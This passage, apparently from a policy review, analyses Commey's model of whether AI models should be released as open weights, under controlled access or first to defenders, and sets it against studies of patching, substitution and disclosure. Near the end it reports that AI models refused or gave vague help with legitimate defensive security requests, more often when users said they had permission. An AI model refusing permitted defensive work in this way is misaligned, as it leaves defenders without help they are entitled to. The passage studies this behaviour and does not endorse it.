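μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The formula describes a race between defenders and attackers. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes, and the fraction is the chance that the defenders finish first. Commey sets μ at 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average. With λ_S at 0.95, defenders succeed about 9% of the time in a two-week window and about 60% of the time in a six-month window. With no time limit, they would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders are slow (0.5 a year)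 and attackers fast (4 a year), a one-year window gives defenders only an 11% chance of success.

Real organizations may install fixes faster than a μ of 2.5 suggests, but they leave many flaws unfixed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. At a constant rate, that is a μ of about 5.9. But Commey's μ also has to cover finding the flaw and writing the fix, so 2.5 may not be far off. The organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack. If they never fixed the rest, the chance that the six-month window protects against a given flaw would drop from 60% to about 15%.

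The closest rival to Commey's model is in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). The model runs in weekly rounds. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only to find the flaw and build an exploit, or to work backwards from the published patch. Landolt and colleagues estimated how quickly five AI models would complete these steps by asking a panel of simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, to judge benchmark results.

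When attackers and defenders got each new AI model at the same time, progress from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders the newest model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulated draws. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days, which brought the frequency of attacks back to 0.27. That length depends on an assumed penalty for delay and on assuming two flaws at a time. With one flaw, it was 84 days.

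In this rival model, attackers cannot get the new capability until the developer releases it. If Commey's λ_S applied, they would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, which makes a window that long less attractive. The measured lag of open-weight models, about half a year, suggests that the chance could be higher, although Commey warns against treating the date a comparable model appears as the date a given attacker can use it.

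### Which policy wins in the simulation

To compare all four policies, Commey uses a more complicated version in which a large capability gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The simulation varies 13 uncertain inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the strength of safeguards and the losses that persist after release. It calculates which policy is best at 2,048 points spread evenly over the chosen ranges:

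| Policy | Share of points at which it is best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

The simulation gives every part of the chosen ranges equal weight, whether or not that part resembles the real world. The 43.6% figure for safeguarded open release is therefore not the probability that it is the right policy.

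The shares also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so a critic and a proponent could each get the winner they wanted by choosing ranges that looked reasonable. In the paper's first version, which varied 11 inputs, controlled access won at 15.9% of the points. Its share was 6.25% with narrower ranges and 30.4% with wider ones. Controlled access won at 0.8% of the points in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and at 38.4% in the quarter with the most. Attackers' speed mattered less, with controlled access's share falling from 25.7% where attackers were slowest to 11.4% where they were fastest.

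At the illustrative values in that first version, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did slightly better than safeguarded open weights. That window is surprisingly long, since attackers need only 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. Under the head-start formula, lengthening the window from one year to 1.72 raises the chance of success only from 70% to 72%. The extra months are valuable mainly because they postpone opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, which is a reason to delay even if defenders don't use the time well.

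### What the model leaves out

Commey gives all defenders one substitution rate, although a bank and a clinic are very different. Suppose half of all defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.4 a year and the other half never do. The average rate is still 0.70, but 62% of defenders still have no substitute after a year, compared with 49.7% under the formula. On this point, the formula understates what defenders gain.

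How useful the weights are to each defender can matter more than how likely that defender is to find a substitute. A clinic with no hardware or security staff is among the least likely to find one, so its e^(−λt) is large, but its q is small because downloadable weights are nearly useless to it. If the clinic's λ is 0.1 and its q is 0.05, a release adds 0.045 over a year. A well-equipped firm with a λ of 0.70 and a q of 1 gains 0.497, about 11 times as much. Defenders excluded from closed programs may therefore gain little from open weights.

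Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but Moonshot gave both a substitute for Mythos 5 at the same time when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whoever can run the weights first then has the advantage, and a criminal group with stolen computing power may be quicker than a ministry that has to buy 64 accelerators. Commey tested this by adding a delay between publication and use, and open release became less attractive when defenders took longer than sophisticated attackers to start using the weights.

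In the formal model, an AI model either fully replaces Mythos Preview or doesn't replace it at all. In practice, an AI model can replace it for finding flaws but be a poor replacement for investigating a break-in. One would therefore have to run the calculation separately for each task, with different rates and a different c.

Commey ranks policies by their effect on society, while developers also consider profit. Controlled access protects a developer's subscription income even if it doesn't delay any attackers. Open release can help a company set a standard or undercut a rival, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

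### Six unmeasured quantities

Commey lists six things that a developer would need to know before using the model for a real decision:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and at what cost.
3. How long it takes to get from having an AI model to having tested protection in place.
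4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra defense comes from wider participation, and whether capability turns into attacks more cheaply than into protection.
6. How often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay with the defender.

Researchers have partial evidence on the last two and on the time from access to protection. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing companies and organizations with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. After the project began, the Glasswing group's vulnerability disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more per member each month. The Glasswing group's fixes did not slow down. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% on flaws that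 outside researchers reported through one large program.

The share of the group's vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so a 120% rise in disclosures would by itself cut the share by more than half. The result is good evidence that the additional disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. The study also cannot show when users installed the fixes, which is the last part of the time that μ measures.

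Mosk's data show a side effect that Commey's model does not include. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing group's code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some defenders without access to Mythos Preview may have benefited from the restriction because human researchers moved to their software.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was not consistently better at either attack or repair. The study tested AI agents on flaws in five pieces of software for which no public solution existed. Repair scores were higher in two and attack scores in three. GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 on attack and 0.315 on repair, while the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and 0.233. In 92 of 524 tests where the defender had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit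 still worked.

If GLM-5.3's scores measured its usefulness to each side, q_D / q_S would be 0.53, well below the 0.78 that defenders need to gain more than sophisticated attackers over one year at Commey's rates. A release would then favor sophisticated attackers even if no defender had a closed model. The two scores use different criteria for success, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows that the result depends heavily on assuming equal usefulness to both sides.

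The best count of refusals is in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in a national competition. Three AI models refused, deflected or gave only vague help with 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off a machine's weak points. The rate was also higher for requests in which students said they had permission, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for the rest.

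All three AI models date from 2024, so these rates may be far from today's. Of the three, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 still refused 6.6% of requests with its default safeguards, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Downloading a model therefore reduces refusals but does not end them unless the defender also changes the model's behavior. Campbell and colleagues did not measure how long a refused defender would wait for an override. That wait matters most to an incident responder, and providers could calculate it from their own records.
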